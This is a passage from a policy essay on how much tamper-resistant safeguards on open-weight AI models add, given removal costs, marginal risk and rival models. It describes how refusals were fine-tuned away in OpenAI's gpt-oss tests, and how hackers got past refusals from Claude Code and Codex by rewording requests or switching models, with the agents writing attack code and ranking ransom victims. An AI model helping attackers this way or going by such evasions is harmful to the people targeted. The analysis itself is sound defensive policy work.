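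An adversary could instead take an older model without durable safeguards and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published their unfiltered model as it stood before the last 50 billion tokens of training. Someone starting from that version would pay only for the final stage, an eleventh of the total, or about $3,900.

An adversary's cheapest alternative to removing the safeguards is therefore often to improve the best available unguarded model until it matches the guarded one, and the cost of doing so limits how much protection the safeguards can add. If the guarded model is only slightly better, this may cost a small fraction of training from scratch. If it is much better, an older model may be too small or too poorly designed to catch up, however long the adversary trains it. So safeguards can add more protection to the first open model with some dangerous ability than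 to the fifth.

### What budget should a defence be built for?

No defence can stop everyone, so its designers have to decide how much an attacker might spend. In an online discussion, a critic told one of the researchers behind a defence that its test, a single pass through 10,000 examples, was a tiny attack compared with pretraining. The critic said the budget could be $1 million or much more if the aim was to stop the open-source community from unlocking a model. Against China or a large terrorist group, the critic thought a defender should probably assume between 1% and 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The critic had thought about defending against such groups and saw no promising way to do it.

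By that standard, the attacks in the research literature are very small. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, 1% to 10% of pretraining would be 5.5 billion to 55 billion tokens, which is 18 to 180 times as many as O'Brien's team used in their longest attack. That much training would cost only $430 to $4,300. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the range would be $1 million to $10 million, so the critic's minimum for the open-source community would reach the low end.

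The researcher conceded most of this, calling the attacks in the paper "baby" sized and agreeing that safeguards would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch. Nobody had yet worked out how the strength of a defence relates to the budget needed to defeat it. But the researcher still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone who couldn't afford to train their own model.

The researcher also said that a defence near the ceiling would be especially useful in a future where leading models cost billions of dollars to train and governments could detect anyone trying to train one. An adversary with enough money to retrain a model might then be unable to do so in secret. Removing today's safeguards takes far too little computing for governments to detect this way, but removing one near the ceiling would take almost as much as training a new model, so they could detect that too.

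## How should the marginal value of a safeguard be worked out?

A safeguard on an open model is worth only as much as it adds to the difficulty of the easiest way to cause the same harm. If removing the safeguard is the easiest way, making removal harder helps, but only up to the point where another option is easier. If another option is already easier, even a perfect safeguard won't stop anyone.

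### The cheapest route

Besides removing the safeguard, training an equivalent model or switching to another one, a misuser can do without AI. Someone who cares only about the result will pick whichever costs least:

$$C = \min\big(C_{\text{remove}},\; C_{\text{train}},\; C_{\text{switch}},\; C_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Each cost is what it takes to reach the same harmful result, including time and skill as well as money. Using a free model that is much worse at the task still has a cost, because the misuser has to make up the difference some other way. Doing without AI can take very little effort. Anyone can write a fraudulent email by hand in a few minutes, so a safeguard can add at most those few minutes of work.

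Suppose a better safeguard raises the removal cost from $C_{\text{remove}}$ to $C^{*}_{\text{remove}}$, and let $C_{\text{other}}$ be the lowest of the other three costs. The misuser then has to pay this much more:

$$\Delta C = \min\big(C^{*}_{\text{remove}},\, C_{\text{other}}\big) - \min\big(C_{\text{remove}},\, C_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The result is zero if $C_{\text{other}}$ was already below the old removal cost, and it stops growing once the new removal cost exceeds $C_{\text{other}}$. The safeguard stops the people who could afford the old minimum cost but not the new one.

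### An example with invented figures

The numbers in this example are made up. A thousand people want to misuse a new open model. Of these, 700 can each spend $100, 250 can each spend $10,000, 49 can each spend $1 million, and one can spend $100 million. Removing the model's safeguards costs $50, so everyone can afford it. The developer then finds a way to raise that cost to $50,000. Training an equivalent model would cost $20 million, and getting the same result without AI would cost $5 million.

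| Situation | Cheapest route with the better safeguard | Can still go ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute exists | $50,000 | 50 | 950 |
| An equal unguarded model is free | $0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One person shares an altered copy | $50,000, then $0 after the upload | 50, then 1,000 | 950, then 0 |

With no substitute, the safeguard stops everyone who has $10,000 or less. Raising the removal cost to $500,000 would stop nobody else, because no one in the example has a budget between $10,000 and $500,000. Raising it above $1 million would stop another 49 people. Raising it past $5 million would make no further difference, because the one person left could achieve the same goal without AI for less.

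A free model of equal quality makes the same safeguard worthless. If the free model is slightly worse, and $2,000 of fine-tuning would make it as good, the cheapest route costs $2,000. The safeguard then stops the 700 people with $100 but not the 250 with $10,000. A safeguard that cost $2,000 to remove would stop the same people.

Suppose only the 50 people who can afford removal could make the altered copy, and each has a 2% chance of sharing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody shares it is 36%, so on average the safeguard permanently stops about 346 people instead of 950. When removal cost $50, all 1,000 people could have made a copy, and somebody would almost certainly have shared one. Raising the removal cost therefore also helps by reducing the number of people who could make and share a copy.

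### Counting harm instead of people

The example treats every misuser as equally dangerous and assumes that anyone who can pay will succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, drop the second assumption in a model of the same kind, which they designed for AI systems that a company hosts itself. They measure a misuser's budget in time and estimate the yearly harm as

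$$R(A) = a\,D \int_0^{\infty} p_A(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt. $f(t)$ describes how much time misusers are willing to put in, and $p_A(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. The subscript $A$ indicates whether the world has no AI system, an unguarded one, or a guarded one.

Safeguards can be modelled as a delay for the misuser. If a misuser needs answers to $r$ requests and can make $Q$ of them a day, an unguarded system takes $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, it takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days to reach the same chance of success, where $E(r)$ is the time spent getting round them. If someone needs 30 answers at three a day and loses 40 days to the safeguards, the job takes 50 days instead of ten, and some people will give up before then.

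On a hosted system, $E(r)$ keeps rising with the number of requests because the company bans accounts and fixes weaknesses. On an open model, $E(r)$ stays flat because a misuser removes the safeguards once and can then make as many requests as they like. For someone who downloads a stripped copy, $E(r)$ is close to zero. A safeguard that takes a misuser a week to get past therefore does less on an open model than on a hosted one, where the misuser has to keep finding ways around it.

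Clymer and colleagues describe their work as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, though they think such a model is generally better than none. The inputs would be at least as uncertain for open models, whose developers can't see who is trying to misuse them.

### Marginal risk

An AI system's marginal risk is the additional harm in a world with the system compared with a world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the idea central to the debate about open models. The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already pose. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet.

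Their framework for assessing a particular kind of misuse has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using AI.
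6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence for the fourth step. The studies can't show by themselves that open models had made things worse, though their findings may still be correct.

The team applied the framework in full to two threats and reached very different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and the results had already harmed people. They add that even if future image models have robust safeguards,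 people will go on misusing the ones already released. In the formula, the cost of switching is already close to zero for that kind of harm.

Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about software flaws in February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 could build working exploits. They said it depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone relying on it today would have to check that assumption again.

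### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible and compared the result with existing models.

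They covered biology and cybersecurity, and imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but without the expertise and computing power to train such a model from scratch. That budget is close to the cost of training one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the training time as 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $5.8 million at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour. Such an attacker is therefore held back more by lack of expertise than by lack of money.

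The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards the better attempts. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests nearly eliminated its refusals without making it less capable. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and to answer expert questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

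They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These are the results for the biology version:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
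| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, and the model stayed behind o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused any of the hacking tests, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

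The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the others for harm. But they may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They had fairly little training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving the data on a subject evidently does little to keep a model from learning it, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

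OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since an existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version on most tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

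The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" level, so outsiders can check the test scores but not the judgement that they were low enough. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR had to get OpenAI's approval for its published review, and it did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

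### The baseline rises with each release

After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the next developer could count it among the existing models when measuring marginal risk. Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 5%. Every model passes, but after 14 releases the risk has almost doubled. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Wallace and colleagues also warn about it, and say developers should consider total as well as marginal risk.

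The essay *marginal risk is bs* argues that developers can also evade the test by adding risk in several smaller steps when a single new model would add too much. Small increases from different developers add up too, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed point in the past. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers often don't make clear which one they use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a developer whose rivals are less careful. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep".

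Of the two baselines, the moving one is usually right for valuing a safeguard. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already free, strengthening the safeguard on a new model stops nobody, however much worse things have become since 2023. But the moving baseline can't show whether the total risk has become unacceptable. A developer who reports only that a new model adds little risk leaves out the total, which is what society most needs to know.

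The baseline should also include only models that misusers can get. GLM-5.3 added little to what Claude Mythos Preview could do, but hardly anyone had access to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2, its open predecessor, and a test of marginal risk should have detected that.

### Each developer can point to the others

Suppose three developers have each released an equally capable open model, and the thousand misusers in the example can choose among them. If only one or two developers add the $50,000 safeguard, it stops nobody, because the misusers can use an unguarded model. If all three add it, they stop 950 people, even though each developer can correctly say that guarding its own model alone would achieve nothing.

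Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

A reader of *marginal risk is bs* gave an extreme example of this, about AI escaping human control rather than about misuse. On the reader's assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third developer could say it had added less than three percentage points to a risk of nearly 90%.

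Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a developer still has to decide what to do while its rivals' models are unguarded. A safeguard that stops nobody still costs money and may make the model less useful. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. Analysts also don't have to assess one developer at a time. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations, which could include a world in which every developer adds the safeguard.

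A safeguard may still have some value if a rival's model is unguarded. According to Williams and colleagues, the rival's model makes the safeguard worthless only if misusers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt that all three conditions usually hold. Easy switching is more plausible between two open models than between a closed model and an open one, since anyone equipped to run one open model can probably run another. Misusers' ignorance of the rival's model may protect more people than the difficulty of switching. If 100 of the 950 misusers with smaller budgets have never heard of the rival's model, the safeguard stops those 100.

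### What changes after release

An assessment made before release can go out of date as people find better ways to fine-tune the model. OpenAI tried to allow for this by testing a fine-tuned version, but it covered only the methods and attackers it anticipated. METR notes that the review excluded anyone with more resources than those attackers. For example, a biology start-up might do major retraining for harmless reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

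The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, accepts that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause later. It asks developers to test again after any important change to the training, design, tools or form of release. Such tests can prevent mistakes with the next model. The framework says that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

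A model's marginal risk can also shrink over time. The more capable other unguarded models become, the less reason a misuser has to use gpt-oss, even if better fine-tuning has made it more dangerous than it was in August 2025. Its marginal risk today depends on which change has been greater, which OpenAI's original study can't show.

### Judging a safeguard and judging a release

Marginal risk is mainly a tool for judging releases, so it has to be adapted to judge safeguards. Let $R_0$ be the expected harm if the developer doesn't release the model, $R_u$ the harm if it releases the model without the safeguard, and $R_g$ the harm if it releases the model with the safeguard. Then:

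$$\text{marginal risk of the guarded release} = R_g - R_0$$

$$\text{marginal value of the safeguard} = R_u - R_g$$

In the invented example with no substitute, only the person with $100 million could cause the harm before the release. An unguarded release would enable all 1,000 people to cause it, and a guarded one would enable 50. The safeguard therefore stops 950 people, but the release still gives 49 people an ability they didn't have before, so it can be a bad idea even with a very good safeguard.

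To decide whether to release the model, the developer would also have to weigh those 49 people against everything the model's other users would gain. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't do this. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Choosing a safeguard is somewhat easier, because once a developer has decided to release a model, most of the benefits are the same with or without the safeguard. The developer only needs to know how much harm the safeguard prevents, what it costs, and how much it reduces the model's usefulness.

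The two calculations are still connected, because a safeguard can't prevent more harm than the unguarded release would have added, unless the guarded release makes the world safer than no release would. OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little to the risk of severe biological or cyber harm even after fine-tuning had removed its refusals. If that is right, the refusals weren't preventing much of that harm, though they may have prevented lesser kinds. A developer who justifies a release by pointing to equally dangerous models elsewhere can't also claim that its own safeguards do much to reduce the same danger.

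## Which misusers would a higher cost stop?

A higher removal cost would mostly stop people with little money or patience, provided nobody gives them a stripped copy. It would barely affect a well-funded crime group or a state. Determined adversaries don't necessarily have money or skill, which weakens the third premise of the futility argument, that safeguards don't change what such adversaries can do. A fanatic with $500 and no programming experience couldn't pay for $50,000 of computing, however determined they were.

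### Money, skill and persistence

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) rates potential misusers on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The levels for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the levels for time range from less than a day to more than six months. A misuser can rate high on one attribute and low on another. For example, a small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time.

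Changing a model's weights takes "expert" skill, the fourth of Zhang's five levels. Running a downloaded model takes only the second level, and typing requests into a hosted service takes the first. So a person who publishes a copy without safeguards lowers the skill that everyone else needs from the fourth level to the second, and a company that hosts one lowers it to the first.

The table below gives a rough judgement, not a measurement, of what different removal costs would change. It assumes that misusers can't get a copy with the safeguards already removed or an equally good model without safeguards.

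| Misuser | Likely means | Tens of dollars | Thousands of dollars | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Pocket money, a free evening | Stops some, mainly through the skill required | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all |
| Low-skilled criminal | Hundreds or a few thousand dollars, weeks | Stops few | Stops many, unless they expect to earn more than it costs | Stops nearly all |
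| Organised crime | Up to millions, specialists for hire | No effect | Little effect | Stops most, unless the profits would be very large |
| Terrorist group | Varies widely, often patient | Stops few | Stops some small cells | Stops nearly all |
| State | Over $10 million, its own experts | No effect | No effect | Little effect, since many could train or steal a model |

Raising the cost from tens of dollars to thousands therefore matters mostly for novices, petty criminals and small cells. It would have little effect on organised crime until it reached millions, far more than it has cost to defeat any defence tested so far. The table's assumption also fails for most popular models today, because copies with the safeguards removed appear within days.

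### Hackers who hardly met a refusal

In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS Research examined a server that an attacker had taken over and used to break into other companies. Their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes more than 1,000 sessions on the server with two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker was using a copy of Claude Code taken from a software developer's hacked server, so he may not have paid for a subscription.

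The attacker was not an expert. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that he edited his CV on the hacked server, which gave the researchers his full name and education history. He often typed vague instructions and left Claude to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Claude also ranked his victims by how much ransom they might pay. He presented the work as an authorised security test. Across all those sessions Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

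This case is awkward for supporters of any kind of safeguard. Both models were closed, and their developers could have blocked his requests or closed the account. Making the same refusal training impossible to remove from an open model wouldn't have stopped him either, because he didn't need to remove it. For this sort of hacking, the main problem was that the models couldn't distinguish a criminal from a security professional. Claude also refused several times when OALABS' researchers used it to analyse the attacker's logs, and one of the researchers argues against making the models stricter.

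The case is limited evidence because it concerns one careless man and two models that were at least a generation old. OALABS thinks their age may have made them less likely to refuse. The case also shows that AI can supply skills a hacker lacks, so a safeguard that could recognise such an attack could have withheld that help. Uren is more pessimistic, writing that the same attacks would now be possible with an open model such as Qwen 3.6 and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

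Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* covers a wider set of hackers who accidentally left their AI logs exposed. Their existing skill largely determined what they got out of the models. One man who understood little about programming, but seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions, got a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model then began to object, and he had to keep arguing with it to get the tool fixed. Skilled hackers built far more effective systems.

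Talos also recorded a Spanish-speaking hacker who switched models. The hacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then gave up and moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the new model copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users. The first model's refusals delayed the hacker, but making them harder to remove wouldn't have helped those users.

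Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. This is weak evidence about hackers in general, because Talos worked from traces left by products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. A criminal who runs an open model privately is less likely to appear in that data.

Organised criminals who can replace seized servers won't be stopped by having to spend a few thousand dollars on removing safeguards. Uren lists criminal services that police shut down and that came back within three to six months. One of them, Bumblebee, a tool for planting malware, disappeared in May 2024 and was back by October. The police operations still caused some disruption. After one shutdown, customers had to rework their methods around a different product, and some sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with.

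Attackers with skill and money may not use open models if a closed one works better. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped a "highly sophisticated espionage campaign" that used its AI to carry out much of the attack (Fortune, 2025).

### Novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of a harm that AI might help novices cause. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.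 Participants received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring what a novice would gain from a model with weakened safeguards. The answer in 2025 was not much:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

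Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

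A safeguard therefore probably had little harm to prevent among novices using mid-2025 models, however hard it was to remove. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a novice with a year to practise might do better than one with eight weeks. The trial also can't show how much a trained biologist would gain, because nearly everyone in it was a beginner.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two publications from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks when people had AI help. In December 2025 Brent and McKelvey concluded that current models do increase the risk of biological weapons. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, so the change in conclusion doesn't show how fast the danger has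 grown.

### Terrorists who like cheap tools

A May article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted AI threats are still hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important.

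CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, published two months later, accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that an open model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap, simple and adaptable, and that no provider can watch the user or cut them off. This doesn't fully apply to the largest models. The article acknowledges that an individual can't run Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at home, although somebody could offer a stripped version as an online service.

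If terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools, a moderate removal cost might deter more of them than their determination suggests. A small cell could decide against a model that needs $10,000 of specialised work and rely on methods it already knows. The cost would deter them only if nobody else did the work and shared the result. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines mistakes by distributors and governments as well as developers.

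*Guardrails Under Test* also reports a trial run of a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed to be for research. Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing a model's safeguards therefore makes a large difference, but someone who merely lies about their purpose can already get a good deal of help without removing them.

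The organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which attackers used AI as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures don't show how many of the attackers would have failed without AI, but they make it hard to dismiss ordinary attacks as a side issue. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat such attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Removing hazardous biology knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from helping someone plan a shooting.

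### What happened when an image generator lost its pornography

Image generators provide something close to a natural experiment, because one company filtered sexual content out of a later open model while the earlier one was still available. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022, after training it on web images that included pornography and some child abuse imagery. In November it released version 2.0, after filtering adult content out of the training data. Many users were angry, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. The company's head, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could fine-tune the model to put such content back. He added that no critic had given a comprehensible reason to publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children.

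In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models that make sexual images. Most such images are of adults and many are legal, but the team treats the counts as a reasonable guide to which models people use for abuse.

| Original model | Sexual content filtered from training data? | Modified versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
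|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

Filtering may not explain all of the fall from 37,075 to 186, because people also made far fewer non-sexual modified versions of version 2. The ratios imply about 76,000 of these for the first model and only about 900 for the second. Some users left because of the filter, and some complained that version 2 was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design or taste may have contributed.

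The filter was also imperfect. Stability AI made it much looser for version 2.1, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023). *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 produced less explicit material than version 1.5 in response to direct requests, but could still produce nudity in response to less direct ones.

Very few people trained version 2 on the content it lacked, although Mostaque had told them they could. Version 1 was free and already did what they wanted. The filter made version 2 less useful for misuse, but there is no clear sign that total misuse fell. Three years later, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) still based its experiments on the design of version 1, because that version was popular with people who make abuse imagery. Stability AI seems to have gone back to training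 on sexual content after the protests, so it probably lost users because of the filter as well.

Child-protection organisations describe a trade in ready-made tools for producing abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that small add-on files, which adapt a general image model, have shifted production from technical specialists to ordinary users. Its analysts found 202 of these add-on models on one dark-web forum. Casper and colleagues write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. As with language models stripped of their safeguards, making these tools harder to produce would deter only the people who supply them.

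Kamachee and colleagues still reject the argument that later safeguards are pointless once an unguarded model is out. Their main concern is video, where the same pattern has begun again with new models. An image generator from 2022 can't replace a good video generator, so safeguards in the first capable open video models could have made a difference. Alibaba's Wan 2 family made up 40% of the search results for ten open video models on the sexual forums the team checked, but only 16% on ordinary forums. Alibaba's technical report devotes one sentence to filtering out sexual content.

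The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the foundation notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, but that its totals depend on where its analysts look. The timing is consistent with new open models driving the increase, but doesn't prove that they did.

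Convenience also affects how many people misuse AI models. In late December 2025, users of xAI's closed model Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of 7,751 an hour, according to figures Kamachee and colleagues cite. Those users could have installed an open model years earlier, but most probably hadn't. Even small obstacles may therefore deter casual users, but only as long as every convenient tool has them.

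### When small obstacles add up

An obstacle helps more when a harmful act takes many difficult steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, and someone with AI help has a 90% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If losing that help lowers the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance falls to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. For a task with only one step, the same loss lowers the chance from 90% to 80%, which would hardly change anyone's plans.

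The difficulty of removing safeguards doesn't work quite like this, because someone who removes them once gets the model's help back at every step. The multiplication protects against people who can't or won't remove them and carry on with a worse tool. It also requires that the model helps at many of the steps, and the novice trial found only weak evidence of that.

Making a biological weapon fits these conditions best. It takes many steps, several of them physical, and each failure uses up materials and time. Few people attempt it and one success could be catastrophic, so stopping even a handful of them could matter a great deal. Data filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking.

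Hackers usually lose little when an attempt fails, and they can use software to repeat it thousands of times. They can also reuse a working tool on many targets. Making safeguards harder to remove might still stop low-skilled criminals from using the most capable models for complex break-ins, but only if those models also refused requests that came with a plausible cover story.

Someone making abuse imagery may need only a few minutes, because a shared tool automates nearly all of the process. Safeguards against this misuse therefore matter most on the first model that can produce a new kind of image or video.

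### The most dangerous people are the hardest to stop

Sceptics can accept all this and still object that it leaves out the misusers who could do the most harm. The effort or expense of removing a safeguard won't stop a state or a rich criminal group. Talos found that skilled hackers also gain the most from AI. Suppose a safeguard stops 950 of 1,000 misusers, but each of the other 50 does 100 times as much damage as each person it stopped would have done. The safeguard then prevents only about 16% of the harm.

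That is a strong objection to judging safeguards by the number of people they stop. But a state with its own laboratories and hackers could do much of the damage without an open model, so its total capacity for harm overstates what the release adds. AI could still help states. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Safeguards on open models would do little to stop such programmes.

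The people a higher cost could usefully stop fall between the novices and the states. They have enough knowledge and patience to do serious harm with help, but not enough money or AI skill to remove a strong safeguard themselves. Zhang's extremist cell would be one example. The third premise is wrong about such people, however determined they are, if removing the safeguard costs more than they can raise and nobody gives them a copy of the model without it.

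## Is it worth delaying misuse that cannot be prevented?

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still prevent harm if people use the time before it fails to fix what misusers would attack. In 2026, defenders of computer systems had about five months to do this because developers kept the weights of the best models private, and they used some of that time well. Safeguards built into the weights of open models have not yet produced a similar delay.

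### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but once one developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. At first only a few organisations have a dangerous ability, and everyone else can see that it will spread. The buffer lasts until models with the same ability are widely available.

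Toner therefore rejects attempts to permanently prevent dangerous models from spreading. She imagines that building a bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants but would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

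She does favour short delays, such as the months or years that usually pass before an open model matches a closed one. Better forecasts also lengthen this buffer by letting defenders start sooner. Much of their work needn't involve AI. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is open to safeguards on models as one part of such a strategy.

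Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short or the repairs too hard. Somebody may also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would give defenders no warning.

### What two months can be worth

An example with invented figures shows when a delay helps. Suppose a new hacking ability would do $h$ = $100 million of damage a month to an unprepared world. Defenders begin repairs as soon as a closed model shows the ability, work at a steady pace and finish after $D$ months. If misusers get the ability in month $T$, the total damage is

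$$L(T) = \int_T^{D} h\left(1 - \frac{t}{D}\right)dt = \frac{h\,(D-T)^2}{2D}$$

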